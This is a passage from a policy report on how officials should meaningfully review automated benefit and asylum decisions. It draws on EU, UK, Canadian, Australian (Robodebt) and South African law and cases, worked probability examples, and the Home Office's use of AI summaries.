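Finally, the AEPD asks whether the reviewer has the practical means to do the job. The procedure and the software must let the reviewer intervene before the decision takes effect. The reviewer must be able to find out how the office collected the data and what the system left out, which in Tully's case would include the landlord's letter. The reviewer must also have enough time. The AEPD calculates that someone checking 100 reports of 100 pages every day would need to read 21 pages a minute.

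The same calculation applies to a benefits office, with less extreme numbers. An official with forty files and six working hours left has nine minutes for each. Calling Tully's school could take all nine if the payroll clerk is at lunch.

The Dutch Data Protection Authority's *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation draft, is for people who design reviews as well as those who carry them out. It warns against using it as a checklist, because some of its questions won't suit every process. Several would still be useful in any benefits office: whether reviewers can disregard, add to or correct the data, whether they have information that the system lacks, and whether they could make the decision without the system.

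The draft gives examples of why these matter. A misplaced comma can make an amount look like fraud, and an address field may be empty because the person has a protected address. In another example, a manager receives an alert that an employee is underperforming and sees at once that the system has picked the wrong person. The manager may formally have all the authority the law requires, but has never received instructions for changing anything in the system.

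The Dutch authority expects a reviewer to know how to make the decision and to have a general understanding of how the algorithm reaches its results. It suggests a team where one person can't know enough about both. That would suit a rent office where experienced caseworkers know the hardship rules and two analysts understand the fraud score, provided the analysts answer the caseworkers' questions before the decisions go out.

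The Dutch authority also doubts whether checking a finished output is as meaningful as taking part earlier. If the system only gathers the pay records, the official still has to work out what they mean. An official who becomes involved only after the system has produced a recommendation to refuse is reviewing an existing conclusion. The authority accepts that a thorough analysis at this stage can still be meaningful.

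The draft acknowledges that more human judgement is not always better. People have biases of their own, and they may judge some factors less accurately than an algorithm does. The draft has no more legal force than the Spanish note, since both are regulators' views of how to apply the GDPR.

### Competent overseers under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act imposes its main duties on *high-risk* systems. Annex III lists the uses that can make a system high-risk, including AI that public authorities use to evaluate people's eligibility for essential benefits or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. A model that learned to score fraud risk from past claims could well qualify as high-risk. A program that only executes rules written by people falls outside the Act's definition of AI.

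Article 14 requires the provider, usually the supplier, to build the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Under the text adopted in 2024, the overseer must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, spot malfunctions and interpret the output correctly. The overseer must also be able to stay alert to automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system.

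Under Article 26, the *deployer*, the organisation that uses the system, must assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training and authority, and must support them. For a rent office, this means being able to say who the overseers are, what training they have had and which outputs they may reverse, even if the software it bought has a good override button.

These articles require less than the ICO's criteria in one respect, because for most systems Article 14 does not require a person to examine each output before the office acts on it. An office could have capable overseers who watch for faults across thousands of claims and still make solely automated decisions under the GDPR. It would have to comply with both laws.

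The rules for Annex III systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), dated 8 July, postponed them. They now apply from 2 December 2027, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), and those for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028. One reason for the delay was that Europe's standards bodies had missed two deadlines for the technical standards that providers were supposed to follow.

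The transitional rules in Article 111 of the 2024 text gave public authorities until August 2030 to bring systems already in use into compliance. A Spanish or Dutch office with such a system therefore can't yet rely on Article 14 to get a better screen from its supplier, although it could write the same requirements into its next contract. Article 22 of the GDPR applies to the office in the meantime.

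### Canada's impact levels

Canada's federal government bases the amount of human involvement it requires on how much harm a decision could do. A department must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, which places the system at one of four levels. A decision's effects are small and easy to reverse at Level I, moderate and probably reversible at Level II, high and difficult to reverse at Level III, and very high and irreversible at Level IV.

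The Government of Canada amended its Directive on Automated Decision-Making on 24 June 2025, according to its *Progress on AI in government*. The earlier text, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, required a person to make the final decision at Levels III and IV. The proposed amendments, set out in the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), kept that threshold and added detail to the rules above and below it.

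Under the proposal, a system at Level I or II can decide without direct human involvement, but people take part in quality assurance and can override its decisions. At Levels III and IV, people review the system's decisions or recommendations for accuracy and appropriateness, and can override them. Staff at these two levels need recurring training that covers technical aspects of the system. Departments should check these details against the adopted text, because the proposal is only a guide to it.

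Tully's supplement shows how hard it can be to choose a level. The office can reverse a refusal next month by paying the arrears, which suggests Level II. But she could lose her home in the meantime, and the arrears would not get it back. An assessment based only on the money would let the system refuse her without an official's involvement.

The proposal also required departments to document complaints, unexpected effects and human overrides, and to use these records to find and correct problems. If officials at Tully's office kept overriding refusals because of duplicate pay records, the department would have to check the payroll feed.

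### The tests side by side

The table compares what a review should involve under each set of rules. The GDPR row follows the EU guidelines, the UK row follows the March 2026 draft, and the AI Act row follows the 2024 text. The Canadian row gives the 2024 proposal for Levels III and IV.

| Rules | Access to data | Authority to change the result | Timing | Competence | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
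| EU GDPR, Article 22 | All relevant data | Authority to change the decision | During the decision process | Competence to change the decision | Degree and stage of human involvement, in the data protection impact assessment |
| UK GDPR, Articles 22A–22D | Relevant data and factors behind the decision | Discretion and authority to alter it | Before the decision applies, in every case | Training in the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks | How the person was involved in the decision |
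| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Enough to interpret the output correctly | Power to disregard, override or reverse an output | While the system is in use | Necessary competence and training, with support | System logs |
| Canada, Levels III and IV | Enough to check accuracy and appropriateness | A person makes the final decision | During the decision process | Recurring training, including technical aspects | Overrides, complaints and unexpected effects |
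| Spanish criteria | Case data, how the office collected it, and context the system left out | Power to alter the outcome, free from pressure | Before the decision applies, with enough time per case | Ability to evaluate the decision and the system | No separate criterion |
| Dutch draft | All relevant factors, including some the system lacks | Power to overrule without practical obstacles | Before the final decision, possibly at several points | Knowledge of the decision and a general grasp of the algorithm | A clearly described process |

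The rules differ most on records. An impact assessment under the EU guidelines describes how the office intends to involve people, so it can't show what happened when an official decided Tully's claim. The ICO's record can show this if the official writes more than "reviewed". The Canadian record is better for finding faults that recur across cases, but it would omit a careful review that ended in agreement.

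The ICO's five criteria are a reasonable base for an office that has to choose a single standard. The office could add the AEPD's check on time and the Canadian practice of learning from overrides.

### When involving a person removes the safeguards

Suppose an official spends half an hour on Tully's file, assumes the doubled February figure is back pay, and refuses the claim. Because the official has authority and training and looked at the data, the refusal is not solely automated, and in the UK the safeguards in Article 22C don't apply. If nobody had opened the file, the same wrong figure would have led to the same refusal, but Tully could have used Article 22C to demand that a person review the decision.

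This is the *threshold problem*, in which safeguards for automated decisions may disappear once a person is meaningfully involved, even if the computed result still largely determined the decision. Even then, Tully could appeal, ask for a copy of her data and have errors in it corrected, and the office would still have its *Tameside* duty to make reasonable inquiries.

She might have more trouble finding out how the system reached its result. In February 2025, in case C-203/22, the Court of Justice ruled that an organisation must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied in an automated decision. Rijo adds that an organisation can't refuse just by claiming a trade secret, but must put that claim before the competent authority or court. But the GDPR guarantees this explanation only for automated decisions covered by Article 22, so if an official was meaningfully involved, the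 office can argue that it doesn't have to give one.

The office is also the first to judge which side of the threshold it is on, and it has an interest in the answer. Between March 2025 and January 2026, the ICO spoke to more than 30 employers about recruitment software. Inside Privacy reports that many described their tools as support for human decisions, but that the ICO often found no meaningful human involvement. These employers had volunteered to talk to the regulator, and public bodies may behave differently. Still, a benefits office could make the same mistake, and its claimants would find it hard to notice.

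A review that meets the ICO's criteria gives claimants in advance the human intervention they would otherwise have to request, and most people never request it. This partly supports the argument that claimants lose little, but the review replaces only one of the safeguards. The official who mistook the duplicate payment for back pay could have met all five criteria without telling Tully what income figure the office was using or asking her about it.

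In the EU, SCHUFA can bring a score within Article 22 even when an official at another organisation signs the decision. The ruling is less likely to apply when the official reviews the case carefully, because the decision then draws less strongly on the score. UK courts may take the ruling into account but don't have to follow it, because it came after the UK left the EU.

Canada largely avoids the problem, because a department can't escape the directive by adding an officer. Under the 2024 proposal, if a department using a system above Level I refused a client a benefit, it would also tell the client how officers had used the output. Article 86 of the AI Act similarly gives people a right to an explanation when a deployer bases a significant decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, whether or not an official was involved.

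These rules have their own thresholds, though. The Government of Canada excludes plain calculations, and the AI Act excludes purely rule-based programs. The ICO's draft similarly says that software isn't making a decision of its own when it applies a rule that a person has already set, such as which payment cards a shop accepts. But the draft also treats the refusal of a benefit as a significant decision, so it is unclear whether an automated income test would count as a decision.

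An office can avoid much of the difficulty by giving every claimant the safeguards, whether or not an official was involved. The ICO already recommends something similar where an organisation can't tell which people a decision will affect significantly. Giving everyone the safeguards would take more staff time, mostly to read the replies. But if the office had sent Tully the three monthly pay figures and asked whether they were right, she would probably have spotted the doubled one before any official had to.

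## Checking the data used in the case

Showing claimants their figures catches some errors, but a claimant can't correct a record she is never shown. An official therefore has to check the data before relying on anything the system computed from it. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's guide *Automated Decision-making* (2007, updated 2019) tells Australian agencies to use accurate, up-to-date and complete information. It also describes data matching as a way of automating fact-finding, so software may already have settled most of the facts by the time a file reaches the official.

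The six questions below are in a practical order. For example, an official who checks the pay figures before confirming whose they are may waste effort on another person's data.

### Is this the right person?

Systems link records from different databases by comparing names, birth dates, addresses or identity numbers. The official needs to see the details from the application next to those on each linked record, and to know whether they matched exactly or only in part.

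Suppose another Joan Tully, born on the same day, works in a hospital 300 kilometres away. If the system added her wages to the canteen worker's, the arithmetic would be correct, but the total would match neither woman's earnings. Typical signs of this error are an employer the claimant never mentioned or two full-time jobs in the same week.

The official should stop if any identifier differs or if a record doesn't fit the rest of the application. It is better to ask Tully to list her employers since December than to ask whether she works at the hospital, because naming the hospital could reveal another person's private details.

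### Where did each fact come from, and when?

Each fact needs a source, the period it covers, the date when the source recorded it and the date when the office copied it. The school might pay Tully in February, report the pay on 3 March and correct the report on 12 March. If the office copied the record on 10 March, it has the wrong figure, even though the tax authority now has the right one. (Keeping the version that the office used, known as data versioning, lets a later reviewer see this.)

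Old records often look like current ones. A database may still list someone as a student because nobody entered the date she left college. The official should make inquiries when a record is older than the period the rule covers, or when two sources conflict.

Agreement between sources can also mislead. The tax authority and the rent office both had 2,760 for Tully's February pay, but both had taken the figure from the school's payroll file. Only the school could say whether the figure was right.

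### Is the fact legally relevant?

Peter Osei's pay record was accurate, and his employer had paid him the 90 for train fares, but that payment wasn't income under the scheme's regulations. To notice this, an official needs the legal definition of income on the same screen as the figure, and a breakdown of what the figure includes.

The usual error is a field that has the same name as a legal term but different contents. A column called "income" might contain pay before tax, pay after tax or every deposit in a bank account. If the official can't tell which, or if another body collected the figure for a different purpose, the official should ask the office's lawyers or policy team. Their answer will probably affect many other claims.

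### Did someone measure the figure, or did the system derive or assume it?

A payslip records what an employer paid for a period, so this report treats it as a measured value. Tully's average of 1,840 is a derived value, because the system calculated it from three other values. An assumed value replaces missing information, for example when a system enters the typical rent for an area because the tenant left the rent box empty.

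The screen should label each kind of figure and let the official open the formula and data behind a derived one. The official should be suspicious of identical amounts in every period, particularly if the person does casual work. When a decision depends on a derived or assumed figure, the official should find out what would have to be true for it to be right, and whether that is true of this claimant. If the screen can't show how the system got the figure, the official shouldn't use it against anyone.

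### What is missing?

Missing facts are the hardest to notice because most screens display only the facts the system has. A better screen lists every fact the rule requires, leaves the unknown ones blank, and shows any unopened attachments, which would include the letter from Tully's landlord.

Some systems treat a blank as zero or as "no". This can favour the claimant, for instance when an employer reports late and the system shows a month's pay as zero.

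The official can calculate whether a missing figure could change the result. If a tenant earned 1,400 and 1,450 in the first two months and the third figure is missing, the average is below 1,500 if the third month's pay was below 1,650. A tenant with a fixed salary of about 1,450 will almost certainly qualify, but one who works irregular shifts might not, so the official should ask for the payslip.

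### What does the person say?

The claimant's own words should appear next to the figure they concern, because a summary may leave out an important detail. Claimants also give better answers to specific questions. "Our records show that you earned 2,760 in February. Is that right?" is much easier to answer than a request to confirm their income.

Whenever a claimant gives an explanation that would change the result if true, the official has to stop and test it against evidence outside the disputed record, such as a payslip or a call to the employer. A claimant's silence is weak evidence against them, since they may have moved house or thrown away the payslips.

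### Robodebt and the averaged income

Australia's Department of Human Services ran Robodebt, a scheme meant to recover benefits from people who had under-reported their earnings, from 2015 to 2019. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes the method, drawing on the report of a royal commission, a public inquiry into the scheme.

The department took a person's employment income for the year from tax office records and spread it evenly over the year's fortnights. It compared this average with what the person had reported for each fortnight. If the average was higher, the department invited the person to prove that they had not under-reported. Those who failed to do so received a demand for repayment.

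Suppose a person earns 1,000 dollars a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses the job and claims benefit for the other 13 with no income. The annual total is 13,000 dollars. Dividing it by 26 gives 500 dollars for every fortnight, including those without work.

Suppose a recipient can earn 150 dollars a fortnight (the *free area*) before losing any benefit. Above that, the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned (the *taper*). The averaged income exceeds the free area by 350 dollars a fortnight, so the benefit should apparently have been 175 dollars lower each fortnight. Over 13 fortnights, that makes a debt of 2,275 dollars.

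| | 13 fortnights in work | 13 fortnights on benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Actual pay per fortnight | 1,000 | 0 |
| Averaged pay per fortnight | 500 | 500 |
| Correct reduction in benefit | No benefit claimed | 0 |
| Reduction based on the average | No benefit claimed | 175 |

The true debt is zero. The employer reported the right total and the claimant correctly reported no earnings, so checking either record for mistakes would have found nothing. The false figure is the 500 dollars, which no employer reported. A reviewer who asked whether anyone had measured that figure would have found the problem at once, because it comes from assuming that the person earned the same amount all year. Payslips or the date the job ended would have shown when the person earned the money. Michigan's unemployment fraud system also spread earnings evenly over a period.

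Checking the period each figure covered could also have helped. According to the royal commission's overview, which barnoldlaw (2023) reproduces, the system often averaged pay over whatever employment period the employer had indicated. If the employer in the example had entered the correct dates, the system would have divided 13,000 dollars by 13 and found no debt. An employer's careless entry could therefore cost a former employee thousands of dollars.

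Correct dates did not solve the problem of irregular pay. In an article for The Conversation, the social policy researcher Peter Whiteford cites official statistics for 2014 showing that pay varied from one pay period to the next for about 53% of Australian casual workers. The article also quotes a student who had worked full-time for six months before claiming a study benefit. The department had averaged the income from those six months over the whole year.

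The royal commission found that the method often gave inaccurate results and didn't calculate income the way the Social Security Act required. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, the Department of Social Services had advised before the scheme began that using averages to determine entitlement was unlawful, but the proposal that went to Cabinet mentioned neither the averaging nor the legal obstacle.

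The scheme asked people for their side, but it went back as far as the 2010–11 financial year and treated a failure to disprove the average as grounds for a debt. An article in the Law Society Journal (LSJ) quotes a critic who said this "effectively shifted the onus" of proof onto recipients. Even providing evidence might not help. One person whose pay varied said the benefits agency had told them to guess their earnings and later sent them a huge debt. They supplied some payslips, "but that didn't change a thing", according to the Senate committee report that barnoldlaw (2022) reproduces.

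Comparing annual totals can still give an official good reason to investigate, such as when someone claimed benefit all year and reported no earnings, but an employer reported paying them 13,000 dollars. The comparison can't show which fortnights the person worked, so it can't establish how much they owe. Catherine Holmes, who led the royal commission, made a similar distinction in the preface reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), where she called income averaging "without other evidence" a patently unreliable way to determine entitlement.

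### How large Robodebt became, and how it ended

The original plan covered 866,857 possible overpayments over three financial years, according to passages of the royal commission's report reproduced by Self-Employed Australia. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* puts the number of victims at more than 500,000. The New Daily (2023) gives a figure of 381,000, but that counts only people from whom the government wrongfully recovered money, which totalled more than 750 million dollars.

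The department paused the scheme in January 2017 after public criticism. In April, the Commonwealth Ombudsman concluded that the scheme was consistent with the law, and it resumed. The National Anti-Corruption Commission has since found that one official intentionally misled the Ombudsman during that investigation and that a second had misled colleagues preparing the Cabinet proposal. It cleared four other people.

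The scheme ended soon after the Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior legal advisers, reported in September 2019 that aspects of the averaging were unlawful. In the *Amato* case, the Federal Court then ordered, by consent, that averaged income alone was not enough to establish a debt. The government cancelled the debts that relied on averaging and repaid what it had collected. A class action settled for 1.2 billion dollars, The New Daily reports.

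Several recommendations by the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) would make data easier to check. The Commission recommended that agencies developing measures of this kind document their assumptions, the sources of their data and every step in their data-matching programs. It also recommended that where government automates decisions, it publish the business rules so that independent experts can examine them. These recommendations would help an official find out where the 500 dollars came from, provided that the explanation also appeared in the case file.

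### South Africa's automated checks

South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant pays 370 rand a month to adults with very little income. *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant* (Damons, 2026) reports that about 8 million people receive it. People apply online, and anyone with an income above 624 rand a month is ineligible.

The South African Social Security Agency checks applicants against government databases, including those of the Home Affairs department, the tax authority, the unemployment insurance fund and the student aid scheme. It also asks banks how much money went into each applicant's account. Two campaigning organisations challenged these checks, and the High Court in Pretoria ruled in their favour in January 2025.

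In *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development* (Twala, 2025), both sides accepted that the databases were unreliable. People remained listed after they had stopped studying or receiving unemployment insurance. The agency rejected applicants because their names were in the databases, without checking why or whether the entry was still correct. The judge called it absurd to expect applicants to keep the government's own databases up to date.

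The bank check had a different fault, because it counted every deposit as income. In *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (University of the Witwatersrand, 2026), the legal scholar Mark Gaffley points out that a deposit might be a short-term loan or money received for someone else. If a neighbour sent an applicant 700 rand to buy medicine for the neighbour's child, the applicant would be over the limit without having earned anything.

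The social development department called the bank check one of its most effective and accurate tools, according to Daily Maverick (2026). The check may well be accurate about deposits, but a deposit does not necessarily count as income under the regulations. Twala held that "income" there means money received regularly from work, business or investments. The judge found the fully automated bank check unfair and unreasonable, and declared the regulations behind both kinds of check unconstitutional. The judge also considered it flawed that the bank result prevailed when the two checks conflicted.

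Twala accepted that a scheme of this size needs safeguards against fraud, but found that the government had persisted with the checks partly to reduce the number of recipients. The faults in the data would have kept out eligible people whatever the government's motive.

Appeals offered little help because the regulations barred people from submitting evidence they had not given in their original application, and the online form accepted only the information it asked for. The appeal body therefore had to decide from much the same information as before. The government conceded in court that this restriction was too narrow. Twala removed the word "not" from the regulation so that people could submit new evidence.

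The campaigners' lawyer, Jason Brickhill, later told the Supreme Court of Appeal that people lodge a million appeals a month and that 99% fail. He added that, according to some sources, the databases may wrongly exclude as many as 33% of applicants. *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal* (Roberts, 2026) reports these figures. Most of the people appealing might be ineligible, so a high refusal rate doesn't by itself prove that the appeals process is defective, but it is much more worrying when the rules prevent applicants from showing that the data is wrong.

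The fall in approvals from 10.9 million to 5.6 million between March and April 2022 is weaker evidence. Gaffley attributes it to the new digital process, but the judgment also records that the government cut the income limit from 595 to 350 rand that April, so some people approved in March no longer qualified.

The government's best argument is about scale. Its lawyer warned that involving people in a system with about 15 million registered users would cause "administrative paralysis" (Damons, 2026, in *South Africa*). At nine minutes each, reading 15 million files a month would take about 14,000 full-time officials, while reading a million appeals would take about 940. That is still a large number, but the office could probably automate the first check and have people examine the disputed cases.

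The lawyer also acknowledged that outdated records could wrongly exclude people, but said these people could have their information corrected and appeal. That might help a former student who is still on the student aid database, but it would not help the applicant with the neighbour's 700 rand, because the bank's record of the deposit is correct.

In March 2025, Twala gave the government permission to appeal the whole judgment. The Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026 and had not ruled by 25 November, according to Damons. The High Court's findings may therefore not be final, and the appeal judges could take a different view of how much error is acceptable in a scheme of this size.

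### Why running the check again is not a review

If Tully appealed and the office ran the same program on the same pay records, it would get 1,840 again. This would show that the program gives consistent results, but not whether she earned 2,760 in February.

A second check is useful only if it could catch an error in the first. New evidence from the claimant or a return to the original source can make that possible. Sometimes a human reviewer needs no new evidence because the error is already visible in the file, as Tully's doubled February pay was.

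Once the official has replaced 2,760 with 1,380, it makes sense to run the program again to recalculate Tully's average and her entitlement. The official should also ask the school who else was in the payroll file that it sent twice, because Tully's colleagues in the canteen may have the same error in their records.

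## Checking scores, flags, summaries and earlier decisions

Correcting Joan Tully's average doesn't correct the rest of her file. The system produced the recommendation to refuse and the draft letter before the correction, and both stay on the file until someone replaces them. The old flag about her brother's address also remains, because it never depended on her pay. The official therefore has to check the earlier outputs as well as the data.

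### How an error passes along the chain

Some earlier outputs are labelled as such on the official's screen. Sales (2023), in *Information Law and Automated Governance*, quotes a description of a fraud model at the UK's Department for Work and Pensions that flagged suspicious claims to caseworkers, who then decided which to review first. Computer Weekly's *Everything, everywhere, all at once* describes another of the department's tools, which offers a matching profile for sickness benefit claims. An agent then reviews the case and decides whether to award the benefit. In its risk assessment, the department acknowledged that agents might simply accept the tool's suggestion.

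Other outputs are harder to see. One may be part of another, as the old flag is part of Tully's score of 71. An output can also determine which team receives the file, and so how the official approaches it. Niu (2026), in *The Chancellor Trap*, describes the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority's risk model treated dual nationality as a sign of possible fraud. Applicants classed as high risk then faced rigid enforcement and debt collection. Officers could still review each file in theory, but Niu writes that in practice they could not overcome the presumption of guilt. An early output can therefore settle a case before anyone signs a decision, which was also the concern in the SCHUFA ruling.

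An error can also grow as it passes from one decision to the next. Suppose the fraud model adds 20 points for any past referral to the investigators. If the official had referred Tully in March, the investigators would have found nothing, but a year later her score would be 91 with no change in her circumstances. The next official would see a high score and a past investigation, and might not realise that both resulted from her brother's registration.

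To find such an error, the official works backwards from the output to a recorded fact or a person's judgement. Tully's score of 71 leads back to the flag, then to the data-matching run, and finally to the note that closed the matter. The official then works forwards from the error to every output that used it. Deleting the flag isn't enough if the score stays the same until the next monthly run. Software can list the affected outputs if it stores the inputs to each one. Without such a list, the official has to remember which outputs might have used the flag.

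Besides finding out where an output came from, the official needs to ask whether it answers the legal question, how often it is wrong for cases like this one, and whether it is independent of the other evidence.

### Does it answer the legal question?

Huq uses a hypothetical tool for homelessness applications to show how a tool can predict the wrong thing. It predicts what officers decided in earlier cases rather than whether an applicant meets the statutory test. English housing law, for example, gives priority to homeless people who are vulnerable because of old age, mental illness or disability, among other reasons.

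Suppose officers at one council usually refused applicants who had no doctor's letter, often without asking whether they had a doctor. A model trained on those decisions would learn to predict a refusal whenever the letter was missing. If the next applicant sleeps rough and has no doctor, the prediction is probably right about what an earlier officer would have done, but it gives the present officer very little evidence about whether the applicant is vulnerable.

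Ordinary accuracy testing can miss this problem. If the supplier reports 95% accuracy measured against past decisions, the tool agreed with officers in 95 cases out of 100, including cases the officers got wrong. The council could test the tool better by having experienced officers decide a sample of cases again, with full evidence and without seeing the earlier result, and comparing the tool's results with theirs.

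If the prediction differs from the officer's own view, the officer still has a good reason to read the file again, because colleagues would probably have decided the case differently. But the officer can't cite the prediction as evidence that the applicant isn't vulnerable.

A simple way to check an output is to write down in one sentence what it measures and compare that with the words of the rule. Tully's fraud score measures how closely her claim resembles past claims that the office recorded as fraudulent. The income test depends on what she earned, which the score doesn't measure. At most, the score is a reason for the official to verify her payslips before relying on them.

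### How often is it wrong for cases like this one?

Suppose an office receives 10,000 claims. Of these, 200 are wrong, meaning that the claimant isn't entitled to the money, and the other 9,800 are sound. The system flags 80% of the wrong claims and 5% of the sound ones:

- Wrong claims with a flag: 80% of 200 = 160
- Sound claims with a flag: 5% of 9,800 = 490
- All claims with a flag: 160 + 490 = 650
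- Share of flags that are right: 160 ÷ 650 = 24.6%

About three in four flagged claimants are therefore entitled to their money. There are so many more sound claims than wrong ones that the 5% of sound claims flagged by mistake outnumber the wrong claims the system catches. An official who has heard only that the system finds 80% of wrong claims could easily assume that a flagged claim is 80% likely to be wrong, when the true figure is about 25%.

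The result depends on the *base rate*, the share of all claims that are wrong, which is 2% here. If 1,000 of the 10,000 claims were wrong, the same system would flag 800 wrong claims and 450 sound ones, and 64% of its flags would be right. An office shouldn't use another authority's percentage without knowing how common wrong claims are there.

The average can also hide large differences between groups. Suppose 1,000 of the claimants work irregular shifts, and the system often misclassifies their changing pay as undeclared income. It still flags 80% of the wrong claims in this group, but it also flags 25% of the sound ones.

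| | Irregular shifts | Everyone else | All claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10,000 |
| Wrong claims with a flag | 16 | 144 | 160 |
| Sound claims with a flag | 245 | 245 | 490 |
| Share of flags that are right | 6% | 37% | 25% |

An official who applied the 25% figure to a shift worker would think the claim was four times as likely to be wrong as it really is. For Tully, who has a steady canteen job, the same figure would be too low. The office should give officials the figure for the relevant group if it has enough past cases to calculate one. Neither figure comes close to proving that a particular claim is wrong.

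Of the 9,350 claims that the system doesn't flag, 40 are wrong, or about one in 234. To discover this, the office would have to check a random sample of unflagged claims, and a sample of 500 would contain only about two wrong ones. Without such a sample, the office has no sound basis for telling its officials that the system finds 80% of wrong claims.

### Is it independent of the other evidence?

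Suppose the file has a second flag that, like the first, appears on 80% of wrong claims and 5% of sound ones. How much evidence it adds depends on whether its errors are independent of the first flag's.

They are independent in the sense needed here if, among sound claims, the first flag doesn't make the second more likely, and the same is true among wrong claims. The official can then apply the percentages again, this time to the 650 claims that already have one flag:

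- Wrong claims with both flags: 80% of 160 = 128
- Sound claims with both flags: 5% of 490 = 24.5
- Share of double-flagged claims that are wrong: 128 ÷ 152.5 = 83.9%

A second independent flag would raise the probability from about 25% to about 84%, which would be a strong reason to investigate.

But suppose the system computes both flags from the same population register. One marks unreported adults in the household and the other marks addresses with too many residents. If the register still lists a brother who has moved out, that entry triggers both flags. In the extreme case, the second flag appears on exactly the same claims as the first. Then 160 of the 650 claims with both flags are wrong, so the probability that such a claim is wrong is still about 25%. An official who treats the second flag as independent evidence will wrongly put the probability at 84%.

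Flags often partly overlap. If the second flag appeared on 90% of the wrong claims that already had the first and on 60% of the sound ones, 144 of 438 double-flagged claims would be wrong, or 33%. The second flag would add some evidence, but far less than it seems to. An office can measure the overlap by checking what percentage of the claims with the first flag that turned out to be sound also had the second. If that percentage is well above 5%, officials shouldn't treat the flags as separate evidence.

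For a single file, the official can list the source of each output. If two outputs share a source, the official should count them as one piece of evidence until someone shows what the second one adds. The same applies to a score and its components, such as Tully's score of 71 and the old flag.

Earlier decisions need the same check, even though a person signed them. Suppose another team refused Tully a heating grant last winter. If an official from that team visited her home and found her brother living there, the refusal is evidence about who lived there at that time. If the official only accepted a recommendation based on the old flag, the refusal adds no evidence beyond the flag. The present official needs the reasons and evidence behind the earlier refusal, and should check whether the grant had a different rule on who counts as a household member.

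### Summaries and what they leave out

A summary is also an earlier output. Unlike a score, which adds something to the file, a summary affects which parts of the file the official reads first, and perhaps which parts the official reads at all.

The UK Home Office decides asylum claims and uses a large language model to summarise applicants' interview transcripts, which can run to 50 pages or more. Its *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes pilots held in 2024. Officers who had the summaries reviewed a transcript 23 minutes faster on average than a comparison group, taking about 49 minutes instead of 72. A check of sampled decisions found similar quality in both groups.

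The pilot can't show whether officers would notice a bad summary, because technical specialists first reviewed every summary and removed the 9% that were inaccurate or had missing information. The officers interviewed said that the summaries had not influenced their decisions. They may well have been right, but they couldn't have reported the effect of a fact that a summary left out if they never saw that fact.

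Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* reports that all asylum caseworkers have had the tool since April 2026. The group campaigns against AI in immigration decisions, and it drew on ministers' answers and letters and on freedom of information responses. It reports that Home Office experts checked 0.3% of the summaries produced between April and July, and that the error rate in this sample was higher than in the pilot. Even at the pilot's rate, about 90 of every 1,000 summaries would be faulty, and the experts would check only three of the 1,000.

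The Home Office relies on officers to make up for this. The responsible minister, Norris (2026), in *Asylum*, told Parliament that they must read all the evidence and case notes before deciding a claim. A legal opinion, Open Rights Group's *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government* (2026), doubts that they do. It argues that checking each summary against the whole transcript would use up nearly all the time saved, so officers probably rely on the summaries to some extent. This doesn't quite follow, because officers in the pilot described the summary as a refresher, which can save time for someone who read the transcript last week. The summary is much riskier for an officer opening the file for the first time.

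References to the transcript would help, but the designers left them out of the pilot to keep the tool simple. With a page number beside each sentence, an officer could check a doubtful statement in a minute. Page numbers are less help with omissions. Suppose an applicant says on page 6 that he left after a dispute about land, and on page 38 that the police had detained him for his politics. A summary that mentions only the land dispute could have a correct reference for every sentence and still omit the most important fact in the claim. Open Rights Group's *Automating the Hostile Environment* (2026) warns that omissions may affect outcomes in ways that are "neither transparent nor predictable".

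The legal opinion from the Open Rights Group suggests replacing the summary with an index. The index might list paragraphs 10, 34 and 56 as containing the references to torture, so that the officer would read the applicant's own words. An index can also omit a paragraph, but an officer is less likely to mistake it for the evidence. The opinion also calls for software that makes officers view the source material and keeps an audit trail of each step, to verify that they have not discarded it. The trail can prove that an officer opened a page, but not that the officer read it.

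Another safeguard would be to show applicants the summary before the decision. The man who told the interviewer about his detention would quickly notice that it was missing from the summary. According to the group's later investigation, applicants still don't even learn that the Home Office uses the tool.

Niu proposes *negative provenance*, a record of what the system left out. When software searches a collection of documents and passes only some of them to a language model, it would save three lists: the material the model received, the documents the search found but excluded, and the passages cut for length. Each exclusion would have a standard reason code. In a benefits system, a similar record would show which data sources and facts went into the case file and which did not. Tully's record would have an entry such as "landlord's letter: not used, no matching field", so the official would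 know to open the letter.

This works best where software makes a separate choice about each document. A language model that condenses one long transcript doesn't produce a list of rejected sentences, so there may be no exclusions to log. The designers could instead make the tool link every sentence of the summary to a passage in the transcript and shade the passages that have no link. Most of these would be greetings and repeated questions. The officer would still have to look through them, but the shading would show that the summary hadn't used page 38.

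### When to show the official the output

An office can show the official a score or recommendation at the start, after the official has formed a provisional view, or not at all. This choice makes sense only for outputs that assess the case. The official needs Tully's average to apply the income test, so there is no reason to hide it.

Showing the output at the start is quick and can direct attention to a real problem, such as a payslip in an unusual format. But the official then reads the file knowing what the system concluded. Seeing a fraud score of 71 can lead them to read doubled pay as undeclared income when they would otherwise have seen a clerical error. Studies of reliance on scores give some support to this worry.

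A draft decision influences a reviewer even more, because anyone who rejects it has to write another. Niu compares this with Ming dynasty China, where secretaries attached a slip with a proposed reply to each document that reached the emperor. The emperor could reject any proposal but had too many documents to work through, so the draft in effect became the decision. A benefits office should therefore show the draft letter last, whatever it does with the score.

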